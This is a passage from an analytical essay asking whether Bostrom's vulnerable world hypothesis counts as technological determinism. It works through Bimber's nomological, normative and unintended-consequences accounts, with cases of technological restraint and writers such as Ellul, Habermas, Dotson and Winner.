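| Nuclear weapons | States gave up most of the 31 to 38 programmes they began or considered | Lasting so far in many states, but others have the weapon | National decisions, with treaties and pressure against proliferation |
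| "Death dust" radiological weapons | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned them | Lasting so far | National governments, including Cold War rivals |
| A 10-gigaton nuclear bomb | Edward Teller's plans stayed on the drawing board | Lasting so far | A national weapons programme |
| Weather control in war | The US ended its Vietnam-era programmes | Abandonment after use | International treaties |

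None of these cases can show that people have avoided a technology for good, because somebody might still build it. The "lasting so far" cases all date from the nuclear age, which is short compared with Bostrom's "at some point". If a taboo has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has about an even chance of lasting 70 years but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500. A record of several decades therefore fits both a permanent taboo and one that will fail within a few centuries.

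Many of the cases are also local. Japan restricted guns that other countries already had, and the Soviet decision about OGAS didn't prevent the internet. States that gave up nuclear weapons programmes made the world safer, but humanity still has the bomb. The development claim requires only that someone attain the capability. The 10-gigaton bomb is better evidence of restraint because, as far as the public record shows, nobody has built one.

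Maas finds that people apparently gave up some technologies because they thought them unworkable, too costly or redundant, and others because of political instability or bureaucratic infighting. In only a few cases was the cause real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. Restraint based on cost is likely to weaken when the technology gets cheaper. Maas also lists conditions that seem to have helped restraint, such as a long and uncertain path to the finished technology, no profitable uses along the way, and a single institution in charge. A government can cancel a nuclear-powered aircraft because hardly anyone else could build it. But a Type 1 black ball is by definition within reach of many people once it is easy to use, so the best chance of stopping it would come earlier, while the research was still expensive.

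Still, the cases count against any claim that a semi-anarchic world always builds what it can. The Cold War powers gave up radiological weapons without a world government or universal surveillance. Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though those chemicals were already in wide use. But he calls attempts to suppress scientific knowledge half-hearted and ineffectual. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish work on fission, but others refused.

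The two bodies of evidence are biased in opposite directions. Lists of multiple discoveries leave out everything that nobody invented. Maas notes that unbuilt technologies tend to end up as obscure footnotes, so historians probably undercount cases of restraint. Bostrom similarly concedes that truly successful attempts to suppress scientific information might never appear in the public record.

### Moving the dates

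Delaying a dangerous technology is still useful even if its arrival is certain, because the timing matters. Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, is based on this point. He therefore thinks the principle is compatible with "plausible forms of technological determinism".

How far people can apply the principle depends on what is fixed. If only the space of technologies is fixed, they may be able to develop a vaccine before anyone can make the disease. If the order is also fixed and the disease has to come first, they can still shorten the time between the two. If the dates are fixed, they can do neither. The "plausible forms" of determinism must therefore be those that leave the dates open, and the historical record gives little support to forms that fix them. Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, says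 that the scientific and technological predecessors of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them.

If a dangerous technology arrives five years before the defence against it, and each month of the gap carries a 1 per cent chance of devastation, the total risk is about 45 per cent. Shortening the gap to two years reduces the risk to about 21 per cent, even though the two technologies still arrive in the same order.

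If one researcher delays the dangerous technology by a month and the defence stays on schedule, the risk falls by about half a percentage point. Devastation in Bostrom's sense could mean more than a billion deaths, so the delay would save millions of lives in expectation.

In a note, Bostrom responds to scientists who say that somebody else will do the work anyway. He argues that if a scientist's work makes no difference to when a discovery arrives, it wastes time and resources and the scientist should stop for that reason, but if it does make a difference, it can do harm. The argument is sound as far as society's interests go, but a scientist might gain money or a career from work that changes nothing. A scientist might also expect to develop the technology more carefully than a rival would.

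The history of multiples suggests that one person sometimes makes very little difference. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone only hours before Elisha Gray. A policy that affects a whole field could make more difference. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of scientists working on a problem, its solution might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He was objecting to efforts to avoid duplicated research, but the same method could be used to delay a dangerous discovery.

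Bostrom gives two other reasons for delay. If civilization is getting better at handling dangerous inventions, it is safer for them to arrive later. Even if devastation were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones had died. But he doesn't think that changing when technologies arrive can solve the problem where destruction keeps a lasting advantage over defence.

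### A fixed map and an open route

Ćirković proposes his map of possible inventions because he thinks Bostrom treats technological development too much like a random process. The map would show which technologies depend on which others, so that people could avoid developing the ones Bostrom calls black balls. He compares the map's users to good car mechanics, who don't know every part in detail but know how the groups of parts work together and which are likely to fail.

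Such a map would describe the fixed space of technologies and the order that their prerequisites impose, but it would not determine which route people take. Ćirković says that even a deterministic map is "still just a map", which can show where it is relatively safe to go but cannot guarantee that anyone will get there. He illustrates the idea with Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which communities share a complete database of human technologies and each uses it to stay at the level of technology it has chosen. One community, for example, crossbreeds maize but does not splice genes.

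A determinist about the route technology takes has to claim much more than Bostrom does. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly says that proving technology's large-scale course inevitable would require re-running history and getting the same result each time. Bostrom's development claim requires only that nearly every re-run in which a semi-anarchic world kept inventing would eventually reach some ruinous capability.

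Ćirković answers the charge that his map would be too complex by citing experts who wrongly declared things impossible. Orville Wright, for example, said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. This defence is awkward for a forecasting project because such examples also show how badly experts can misjudge what is possible. Bostrom also warns that risk assessment can create dangerous information, and a map precise enough to identify a black ball might help somebody develop it.

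## Nomological determinism: do laws of nature and technology fix the outcome?

Even if people are bound to gain a ruinous capability, they might still be able to choose what happens next. Nomological determinists deny this, because they think that technology and the laws of nature leave society only one possible future. ("Nomological" comes from *nomos*, the Greek word for law.)

Bruce Bimber set out nomological determinism in a 1990 article on Karl Marx, which he revised in 1994 as "Three Faces of Technological Determinism". He took the phrase "technological determinism" literally and drew a requirement from each word. To be deterministic, a theory must hold that laws, rather than human will, determine the course of history. To be technological, it must make technology, by which he meant physical artifacts such as machines, a necessary part of those laws. For short, these are the law requirement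 and the artifact requirement.

A theory can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. The theory that climate and soil fix the fate of every society meets the law requirement but gives machines no special role. The theory that the printing press brought about the Reformation, because so many readers wanted what it printed, gives an artifact a large role but fails the law requirement, since the result depends on what readers wanted.

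Bimber thought that only nomological determinism meets both requirements and deserves to be called technological determinism. Normative determinism fails the law requirement because people could change the values that drive it. Unintended-consequences determinism fails it because a result can be unforeseen without a law having made it inevitable. Unforeseen results are also not specific to technology, since tax reforms have them too. In *Is Technology an Autonomous Process?*, Buzzoni (2020) agrees with Bimber about unintended consequences and leaves them out of his discussion. He points out that Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper had used the idea to explain social life in general before Langdon Winner applied it to technology.

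Bimber's test case was Marx. Marx's "productive forces" include workers and their skills as well as their tools, so his slogan about the hand-mill and the steam-mill is a poor summary of his theory, even though it sounds like a law. Bimber found any theory of history that met the nomological criteria implausible, according to *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review on the blog The Frailest Thing of the collection in which the 1994 version appeared. He recommended dropping the language of determinism from debates about technology's social effects.

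### Does technology settle the outcome by itself?

Bostrom's use of "extremely likely" rather than "certain" is only a weak reason to deny that his effect claim is determinist. Someone who believed that a weapon gave every society a 99.9 per cent chance of ruin, whatever its people did, would effectively be a nomological determinist.

The mention of a social condition matters much more. Let T stand for attaining the dangerous capabilities, A for remaining semi-anarchic and D for devastation. Bostrom's effect claim is that

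P(D | T and A) is close to 1.

A nomological determinist who predicted devastation would also have to hold that

P(D | T and not A) is close to 1,

because on that view the social order makes no difference. Bostrom believes the opposite. He argues that effective global governance combined with policing based on ubiquitous surveillance would be enough to stabilize most vulnerabilities, so that research could safely continue even if his hypothesis is true.

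Bostrom lists four possible ways to avoid devastation: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Restricting development would stop the hypothesis's condition, continued technological development, from being met, while the other three would change the semi-anarchic order.

A critic could reply that a way out doesn't matter if nobody can take it. Bostrom thinks that restricting technology and changing motives hold only limited promise, but that a state making full use of existing technology could plausibly stabilize a considerable part of the Type 1 ("easy nukes") range. He worries about whether states would act in time, since the Cold War powers failed to get rid of most of their nuclear weapons although all sides accepted that the danger was real. This worry is about politics, and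 even strong pessimism about politics doesn't require believing that a law of nature or technology rules out a better outcome.

Bostrom's hypothesis is compatible with nomological determinism but doesn't imply it. A determinist could argue that technology also fixes the social order. If the hand-mill produced feudalism, perhaps modern technology produces a world of rival states with imperfect policing, and will go on doing so. T would then bring about A, and A and T together would bring about D. Bostrom's definition allows this, but his own account of how the order might change is much less deterministic. He suggests that societies could drift into near-total surveillance because it is cheap and convenient, which does sound like technology shaping politics. But he also suggests that frightened governments might build such a system in a crash programme, or that they might never find the will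 to do so without clear evidence of a threat. He sees no comparable trend towards effective global governance.

Determinism in the general philosophical sense is the view that the laws of physics and the past state of the universe fix everything, including every human decision. If this is true, the fate of civilization is already fixed, but so is the outcome of every chess game, and technology plays no special role. Bimber's artifact requirement therefore excludes this view from technological determinism. Jose (2025), in *Recasting Technological Determinism*, similarly separates the debate about technology from the metaphysical problem of free will. The debate about technology is over whether people can shape and control their technologies, and someone can answer yes without taking a position on free will.

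### A law about large numbers of people

In Type 1 cases, the effect claim does depend on something like a law, but a statistical one about people. Bostrom assumes that any randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. He says that it then "almost follows from the law of large numbers" that there will be enough such people.

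Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to this group, independent of everyone else's, the total would almost always fall between about 7,700 and 8,300. Insurers can forecast the number of house fires in the same way, without knowing which houses will burn.

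This is the most deterministic part of Bostrom's argument. No single person can change the result by deciding to behave well, because thousands of others remain. But this law summarizes what people want, whereas nomological determinism requires a law that holds whatever they want. If only one person in 100 billion had such motives, a population of eight billion would have about an 8 per cent chance of containing even one of them, and most such worlds would survive with the same weapon and the same physics.

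The fraction is also unlikely to stay constant. Bostrom notes that destroying a city would become a much more salient option once somebody had done it. People's motives would then depend on one another, so a forecast based on independent chances would be wrong, and very possibly too optimistic.

Bostrom argues, however, that small changes in motives would make little difference, because nobody knows how many willing attackers a new black-ball technology would need to devastate civilization. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between one and a million. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the new size and the old one. The probability of that is about 5 per cent, because the range spans six factors of ten and halving covers only one factor of two. If the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude instead of six, the probability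 is about 10 per cent. These figures match Bostrom's rough estimate that halving the residual might reduce Type 1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

Human motives affect the outcome, but a campaign that made half the world's would-be mass murderers harmless would probably achieve very little. The outcome could easily feel fated to the people running the campaign, yet it is not nomologically determined, because a large enough shift in motives would change it. Bostrom doubts that anyone could bring about such a shift without re-engineering human nature worldwide.

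Type 1 is also the case whose outcome depends on the rarest motives. In Type 2a, where a few powerful states have incentives to attack, a change of attitude in two or three governments might be enough to prevent devastation. Bostrom remarks that "safe first strike" would be far less alarming if the states involved felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Type 0, accidental devastation, comes closest to an outcome that nobody's motives affect, since no one wants to do harm.

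### What counts as technology

Bimber's artifact requirement raises a different difficulty, because Bostrom defines technology to include all "instrumentally efficacious templates and procedures", whether or not they are artifacts.

Bostrom gives an example in which the destructive thing is a form of behaviour. In "runaway mob", a crowd kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, so it keeps growing and becomes harder to resist. He says technological innovations could change the conditions that determine how easily such mobs form and spread. The innovation might be a new device, but on his definition of technology it might also be a slogan or a method of recruitment.

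The hypothesis can be read in two ways, and neither yields nomological determinism. On the narrow reading, "technology" means artifacts. This is the right subject for Bimber's theory, but the hypothesis doesn't meet the theory's requirement that technology and the laws of nature fix the outcome, because the effect of the artifacts depends on policing, governance and motives. On the broad reading, "technology" also includes laws, ideologies and forms of organization, which make up a large part of what people ordinarily call society. The claim that technology shapes society then comes close to the claim that society shapes itself, which nobody disputes.

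The broad reading also puts technology on both sides of Bostrom's conditional. A workable constitution for a world government and a reliable way of verifying disarmament treaties would both be institutional designs, so both could be balls from the urn, and fairly white (beneficial) ones. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition would then depend on inventions too, and the contrast between a technological danger and a political remedy would largely disappear.

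Bostrom can reasonably avoid the triviality by distinguishing a template from its use. A constitution drafted by a professor is an institutional design even if no country ever adopts it, just as a weapon may exist only as a blueprint. If technology means the stock of usable recipes, physical or social, then his hypothesis makes the substantial claim that a semi-anarchic world which keeps adding recipes will eventually acquire some that ruin it. But somebody still has to follow the recipe, so the claim is no closer to meeting the law requirement.

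Buzzoni thinks it is a mistake to treat technology as a separate sphere. He finds this assumption in nomological determinists such as the anthropologist Leslie White, who divided culture into technological, sociological and ideological systems and gave the technological one the primary role. He also finds it in normative writers such as Lewis Mumford, who hoped that art, religion and ethics could restrain technology from outside. Buzzoni objects that technology could hardly spread so easily into every part of life if it existed independently of the rest of culture. He adds that treating it as separate encourages people to think of it as a single thing, when it is many different methods.

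This criticism affects the narrow reading of Bostrom more than the broad one, which already mixes technology with institutions and ideas, but it refutes neither. To claim that easily made nuclear weapons would be ruinous without much better policing, one only has to distinguish the weapons from the police, which is easy to do without a general boundary between technology and culture.

### Physical facts and human history

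The best case for reading Bostrom as a nomological determinist comes from his thought experiments, in which he changes a physical fact and keeps human nature the same. In "easy nukes", nuclear bombs are easy to make but nothing else is different, and the same people with the same governments probably destroy their civilization.

His other examples have the same structure. To make a nuclear first strike safe, he supposes that submarines are easy to track, that missile launches are very hard to detect, and that one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much larger area than it really would. Neither superpower could then be sure it could retaliate, and mutual fear might have pushed them into war. For "worse global warming", he supposes that the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases. Emissions that would really warm the planet by about 3°C by 2100 might then warm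 it by 15°C or 20°C.

In each case the physical facts determine whether a vulnerability exists, and no vote or treaty can change them. A determinist might conclude that the laws of physics already fix our fate and that we don't yet know what it is.

But the facts determine only what would happen if people did certain things, so the laws governing the hazards can be strict and still leave open what people do. Chemistry determines which mushrooms are poisonous, but it doesn't follow that chemistry determines who eats them. Similarly, a climate that was extremely sensitive to greenhouse gases would not harm a civilization that ran on solar power.

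The physics of fission stayed the same throughout the Cold War, and by the 1980s the two superpowers had some 70,000 warheads between them. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy believed the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. He also cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding war with each other over the period. If these figures are even roughly right, the same physical facts were compatible with both peace and catastrophe. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability of nuclear war was always very low. Waltz attributes this to governments understanding deterrence and acting accordingly, so even on his view the peace depended on what leaders wanted and feared.

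Some of the "physical" facts depend partly on technology. Uranium is hard to enrich with existing methods, but Bostrom urges scientists not to work on laser isotope separation because it could make enrichment easier. Physics limits how easy enrichment can become, though nobody is sure where that limit is. How hard enrichment is in a given decade depends on which methods people have chosen to develop.

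Buzzoni explains why nomological determinism nevertheless seems convincing by comparing technology to a scientific experiment. Once someone has set up an experiment, it runs like a machine, independently of anyone's decisions, values and interests, and wanting a certain result doesn't help a physicist get it. He thinks nomological determinists exaggerate this real feature of experiments and apply it to technology as a whole. They neglect the personal side, since someone had a purpose in setting up the experiment.

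In Bostrom's story, then, the glass, metal and battery would explode whatever the user's intentions. Whether anyone connects the battery depends on people, and police and governments can try to prevent it.

### Is the test too strict?

Bostrom's hypothesis therefore does not count as technological determinism under Bimber's definition. Allan Dafoe objects that this definition excludes nearly everyone who takes the effects of technology seriously. If he is right, falling outside it is not evidence that the hypothesis is moderate.

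Buzzoni's survey supports the objection, although he uses Bimber's framework. He struggles to name anyone who held nomological determinism in its purest form. His best candidate is Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and even Kaczynski allowed for one free act, a revolution against technology. Thorstein Veblen, William Ogburn and Jacques Ellul come close in places, but Buzzoni says they all concede some influence to individuals or society. He says the same of Heilbroner, even though *Does Technology Drive History?* presents his essay as the representative nomological account. If the standard example doesn't clearly pass the test, almost nobody would count as a nomological determinist.

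Bimber could answer that this was his point. If no sensible person holds the view a term describes, scholars should stop using the term. That is a fair recommendation, but critics who call Bostrom a determinist usually mean that he gives technology too much weight and politics too little, and they could make that complaint without the term.

Other classifications do count Bostrom as a determinist. Jose describes how Carl Mitcham and Katinka Waelbers classify thinkers by whether they believe technology develops by an internal logic or by free human choice, and separately by whether they believe it shapes human affairs or is a tool that people can use in many ways. Mitcham and Waelbers place Bostrom among the "determinist-instrumentalists", who think that technology follows its own logic but that people can still decide how to use it. Their chapter appeared in a 2013 volume, six years before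 the vulnerable world paper, so it can't be a judgment on the hypothesis. The label also fits the hypothesis badly, because a tool that people can use in many ways is nearly the opposite of a black ball.

If determinism is a matter of degree, as Dafoe prefers, the hypothesis is fairly determinist, since it gives technology a great deal of weight. Suppose that a semi-anarchic world has a 1 per cent chance of devastation in a given century before a black ball arrives and a 99 per cent chance afterwards, and that leaving the semi-anarchic condition would bring the chance back down to 1 per cent. Technology and the social order then each make a difference of 98 percentage points. Because the increase in risk requires both the black ball and the semi-anarchic condition, neither can be singled out as what really determines the outcome.

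Dafoe also distinguishes two things a determinist might mean by technology. Artifactual determinism concerns the influence of physical objects, such as the stirrup or the atomic bomb. Functional determinism concerns the influence of whatever performs a function effectively, which may be a machine, a technique or a way of organizing an army. Bimber's artifact requirement excludes functional theories by definition, however deterministic they are in other respects.

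Bostrom is much closer to the functional kind. His definition refers to "a set of capabilities", and it doesn't matter to his argument whether the power to kill a billion people comes from a device, a pathogen or a social technique. The complaint that a broad definition makes determinism trivial is also weaker here. Societies can't simply decide which arrangements will be effective, any more than they can decide which bridges will stand, so the claim that effective arrangements tend to win out is substantial. That claim needs a mechanism, and Dafoe proposes economic and military competition.

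## Normative determinism: do a society's values keep invention going?

Societies may adopt whatever works best because they compete, or because people have stopped judging methods by any other standard. Suppose a town council is choosing a water system. If its members compare the bids only on cost and output, and nobody asks who should own the system or whether residents want the town to grow, they will choose the most productive design. A historian looking back on a century of such choices might think the technology had developed by itself.

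Bimber's normative determinism, in the definition that Buzzoni quotes, requires that people value efficiency and have taken the norms behind technology out of political and ethical discussion, so that efficiency and productivity "become surrogates for value-based debate". A society that argued about its aims and chose efficiency each time would not meet the definition, because its members could still decide differently next time.

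### Ellul and Habermas

The French social theorist Jacques Ellul and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas are two of the best-known sources of this view. Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1954) is about "technique", his term for any efficient means to a given end, which includes office procedures and propaganda campaigns as well as machines.

Ellul thought that custom, religion and taste had kept technique within limits in most earlier societies. Modern people, he argued, instead use calculation to find the one best means in every field. Once they have found it, nobody really chooses any more, since preferring a less efficient method seems irrational. Ellul called this the automatism of technical choice. Each technique also creates problems and opportunities that lead to further techniques, so the system keeps growing. According to EBSCO's *Jacques Ellul's Technological Society*, he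 believed that capitalist and socialist societies shared this ethos of efficiency.

Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, says that critics often mislabel Ellul and the political theorist Langdon Winner as nomological determinists. Ellul's statement that technique "has become autonomous", quoted in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, does sound like nomological determinism. But on Dotson's reading, both thought that technology drives history because societies neglect to examine it politically and leave the decisions to innovators, experts and markets. UMSL's lecture notes, *Technological Determinism*, similarly attribute to Ellul the view that technology need not be autonomous but is becoming so because people have abdicated responsibility.

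Habermas was more selective in his criticism. He distinguished technical questions, about how to reach a goal, from practical questions, about which goals people should live by. Experts can answer technical questions, but people can settle practical ones only by discussing them. In his 1968 collection *Technology and Science as »Ideology«*, he argued that modern governments had taken on the job of keeping the economy stable and growing, and that growth had come to depend on science. Politics then looked like a series of technical problems, which left ordinary citizens with little to discuss. Society seemed to follow the logic of technical progress, although social interests still set the direction and pace of that progress. Habermas called this way of thinking a "glassy background ideology".

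Habermas would see nothing wrong with an engineer designing an efficient dam, but he would object to treating the decision to flood the valley as an engineering question. Ellul was much more pessimistic, since he thought the search for efficiency had already spread to nearly every part of life.

### Norms that could change

Bimber denied that this is determinism, because norms are human and people can change them. Ellul's account of the ancient Greeks may be an example. He says they deliberately rejected technique as an exercise in self-control, and allowed only modest techniques that met material needs without letting those needs take over.

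The Greek example is weak evidence about what norms can do. Heilbroner argued that the Greeks failed to use steam power because they had no industry that could build a proper engine. If he was right, they may have held back from some technologies because they could not develop them. But Bimber's argument requires only that people could adopt different norms, not that the Greeks did.

A norm can still be very hard to change. A manager who stops caring about efficiency may lose the job, and a country that considers doing the same may fear falling behind its rivals. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, points out that "determinism" has a looser, historical sense besides Bimber's strict one, in which to determine something is to shape, limit or decide it. In this looser sense, a legal code determines how courts rule, even though parliament could repeal it.

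Normative determinism can be true in the looser sense for as long as the norm lasts. But *technological* determinism is then an odd name for it, because the norm explains the course of events and the machines result from that norm.

### Explaining progress and recommending it

"Normative" can also describe a recommendation. Ellul used a society's norms to explain why technology keeps advancing, and he deplored the result. Others say that technology ought to keep advancing, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

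The slogan "permissionless innovation" is clearly a recommendation. Dotson traces it to Vinton Cerf of Google and Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank. Thierer holds that governments should allow experiments with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. His advice presupposes that innovation isn't inevitable, since there would be no point in arguing against regulation if it could never stop anything.

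People often confuse the claim that a society will build whatever it can with the claim that it should. Dotson describes a belief in "technological imperatives", according to which "can" implies "ought". He replies that such imperatives would hold only if people realized every feasible innovation, and many promising technologies have failed. But those failures refute only the claim that people *will* build whatever they can. Someone could accept that they all happened and still think that people ought to have tried harder.

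The distinction matters for Bostrom because Cremer and Kemp's charge of prescriptive determinism is about recommendations. His view that permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe is a reason to want progress, not an explanation of what causes it. Whether he is a normative determinist in Bimber's sense depends on how he explains progress.

### The scientific ethos in Bostrom's paper

The clearest passage is in a note about secrecy in research. Bostrom describes the ethos of science as a rule that scientists must extract every ball from the urn as quickly as possible and reveal it to everyone immediately. Under this ethos, science progresses as more balls come out, and scientists are judged by how much they contribute. He adds that the possibility of a black ball "does not enter into the equation".

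This is very close to Bimber's definition. A measure of output has replaced any judgement about which discoveries are worth making, and scientists don't discuss the measure because it seems to them to be what progress means. The description is a caricature, and Bostrom cites no survey of scientists' attitudes. He does give some evidence that openness is hard to restrain. Some of the physicists who resisted Leo Szilard's request for secrecy about fission wanted to see their own work in journals, while others considered openness sacred. More recently, a public dispute about whether to publish some avian flu research drew extra attention to the results.

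Openness also has an advantage over secrecy, regardless of how many people favour it, because a secret lasts only if everyone who knows it keeps it. A single frustrated author can publish in a less careful journal or on a personal web page.

The prospectors who reach into Bostrom's urn want private rewards, "gold and glory, and citations", and might not care about progress at all. But glory and citations depend on the ethos, because other scientists confer them. If scientists began to admire colleagues who left dangerous problems alone, an ambitious researcher would have a reason to do so. Gold, however, comes from buyers, who may want the product whatever scientists think of it.

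The three rules in the ethos affect different parts of Bostrom's argument:

- Extracting every ball supports the development claim, because scientists who follow this rule will not leave a field alone merely because it looks dangerous.
- Working as quickly as possible changes the date. Suppose each invention has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a black ball. A civilization that makes 100 inventions a year has an even chance of drawing one within about 700 years, and a civilization that makes ten a year has an even chance within about 7,000. Since the hypothesis says only "at some point", it could be true of both.
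- Revealing every ball to everyone supports the effect claim in Type 1 cases, where the danger comes from how many people can use a technology. A recipe for a pathogen is less likely to reach the apocalyptic residual if its discoverers keep it to themselves.

The vulnerable world hypothesis does not assume this ethos. The hypothesis begins "If technological development continues", and the ethos and the prospectors' rewards explain why this condition will probably be met. A conditional can be true even if its condition is never met, so if all invention stopped tomorrow, it could still be true that continuing would have led to devastation. The hypothesis also doesn't depend on whether people continue from love of discovery, for money or on government orders.

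Norms could still make the hypothesis false if scientists in a semi-anarchic world kept inventing but never broke a taboo on dangerous research. Bostrom therefore has to assume that no voluntary norm of caution will work that well for that long. This is a much weaker assumption than that efficiency or discovery will always override other values. It is also more plausible, since a few people could defeat a norm of caution by ignoring it.

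Bostrom also treats the ethos as something people can change. He says technology policy should not assume that all progress is beneficial or that complete openness is always best. He suggests encouraging funders and ethics committees to ask whether a line of research would make things easier for bioterrorists. He would have no reason to make these suggestions if he thought no one could influence scientists' values.

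### Belief in inevitability

Some scholars of technology think the belief in determinism matters more than whether it is true. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen allow that technology may not drive history, but say that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. G. Pascal Zachary quotes them in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). Sally Wyatt makes a similar point in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008). In a passage Dotson quotes, she says that dismissing determinism as crude is not enough, because it belongs to a public discourse that puts technology "beyond political intervention and control".

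Dotson calls technological determinism a "governing mentality", a set of largely unspoken assumptions that shapes what people regard as politically possible. He argues that if citizens and officials think technology develops by its own logic, they will see the government's job as helping everyone adapt. They will not seriously consider steering or refusing a technology, so nobody has to defend the decision to go ahead. Technology then does come to govern society, which seems to confirm the original belief, in what Dotson calls a vicious circle.

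Dotson's main example is American farming. In the mid-twentieth century, advocates of large-scale industrial agriculture used the new word "agribusiness", which made such farming sound like the inevitable next stage. The word helped to justify government efforts to centralize farming, and he thinks it contributed to later policies that favoured corporate farms. People who now want smaller farms with fewer chemicals have to contend with both those policies and the belief that industrial farming is inevitable.

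The example shows that the belief and the policies went together, but not how much the belief contributed. Replying to Dotson in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, Hess (2015) objects that ideas are only one of three factors, along with interests and institutions. Large corporations and wealthy donors, for example, spent decades promoting the free-market thinking behind permissionless innovation. Where companies already have the power to block regulation, a belief in inevitability may be mainly a convenient argument for them. Changing people's minds would then achieve little without coalitions strong enough to oppose those companies.

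### Does the hypothesis encourage fatalism?

If belief in inevitability discourages control, it matters whether Bostrom's paper spreads that belief, and one could reasonably say that it does. He writes that if research continues we will eventually pull out the black ball, and that "we cannot un-invent". His urn also makes inventions look like finished objects waiting to be drawn, when people actually design them for a purpose. Two of his main remedies, stronger policing and global governance, change society so that it can survive whatever technology arrives. To a critic like Dotson, this could look like one more demand that citizens adapt to technology.

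Warnings can also produce what they warn about. Zachary's example is the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard mainly wrote and Albert Einstein signed. It warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb and helped to start the Manhattan Project, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. Bostrom notes that many of the scientists justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb but continued after Germany's defeat. Zachary thinks warnings about technology share a deterministic outlook, in which only forceful intervention can limit the danger.

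The case on the other side is also strong. Bostrom wrote about the danger to argue that people should consider controlling it, and in his argument devastation depends on the political order. Thierer advises letting innovation proceed and dealing with any problems later, whereas Bostrom explicitly rejects the assumption that the world can manage any downside after a technology has been invented. He also attacks the most common everyday form of the belief in inevitability, the excuse that somebody else will do the work anyway. The comparison with Einstein's letter is weak in this respect, because Einstein asked the government to speed up experimental work on uranium, while Bostrom asks scientists to stay away from particular technologies.

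Bostrom probably makes readers more fatalistic about whether dangerous capabilities will arrive, but less so about what happens afterwards. Which effect is larger depends on the reader. An official who remembers only the urn metaphor may give up on steering research, while a biologist who reads the advice about laser isotope separation and DNA synthesis may think harder about what to work on.

Which effect is larger has no direct bearing on whether the hypothesis is true. If the paper frightened governments into leaving the semi-anarchic condition and no devastation followed, that would not refute the hypothesis, because its "unless" clause allows for it. If the paper instead persuaded scientists that restraint was futile, it would make a black ball more likely, and critics could reasonably blame how Bostrom presented his argument.

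## Unintended consequences: accidents, side effects and misuse

Scientists can avoid dangerous work only if they can tell which work is dangerous. According to unintended-consequences determinism, they often can't, because technology has effects that nobody can foresee. People adopt a technology for one purpose, and it then changes their lives in ways nobody intended.

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) illustrates unintended consequences with Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland who replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles in the 1960s. The machines let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the reindeer used to people, and the animals became wild again. The herds' fertility fell sharply, possibly because the mechanized roundups strained pregnant females. Many families had to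 sell animals to pay for the machines and eventually left herding. A highly egalitarian society quickly became hierarchical. The Skolts had knowingly chosen a faster way to herd reindeer, but they had not chosen these other changes.

Winner calls this pattern "technological drift". Many technologies, each developed for a narrow purpose, interact in ways that no person or institution anticipates. Nobody is in charge of the combined effect, even though somebody is in charge of each machine. Ordinary politics copes badly with drift and becomes what Winner jokingly calls a politics of "barndoor closure", because people organize to defend an interest only when they know it is under threat, and by then the damage may be permanent.

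Some of these effects were unforeseeable, but others, such as rising noise in cities, were easy to foresee and nobody tried to prevent them. Winner describes the latter as "not not intended". He thinks modern societies expect every invention to do more than its makers planned, and half-knowingly accept the bad surprises for the sake of the good ones. He says that if this is determinism, it is "a voluntary determinism".

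### Does unpredictability determine anything?

Bimber denied that this is determinism, because unforeseen effects need not be inevitable and are not peculiar to technology. Winner's own sources support the second point. He quotes the Athenian statesman Solon, who warned in a poem that "Danger, for all, lies in all action", and he cites Hannah Arendt's view that every deed starts a chain reaction whose meaning becomes clear only when it is over. On the first point, being unable to predict an outcome is no reason to think that only one outcome is possible.

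Dafoe replies that effects which are both strong and unforeseeable amount, in the limit, to hard determinism. Imagine a society that has to choose between two sealed boxes, each containing a technology that will completely transform it. The choice makes an enormous difference, but it cannot express any preference about the result, because nobody knows what is in either box. The society is then no more in control than if a law of history had chosen for it. (It could still refuse both boxes, if it were able to stop everyone from opening them.)

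Dafoe is right that such a society has lost control, but Bimber's point matters more for the vulnerable world hypothesis. The effect claim is a forecast that devastation is extremely likely. Someone who believed that technology's effects were wholly unforeseeable would have no grounds for that forecast, since they would have as much reason to expect technology to prevent devastation as to cause it. Bostrom therefore has to assume that people can foresee quite a lot, at least in general terms, such as what would happen if anyone could destroy a city.

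Bimber advised against talking about determinism, but his three accounts of it are still in use. *Questioning Technological Determinism through Empirical Research* found that all three, including unintended consequences, were significant in its participants' thinking.

### Who intends the harm

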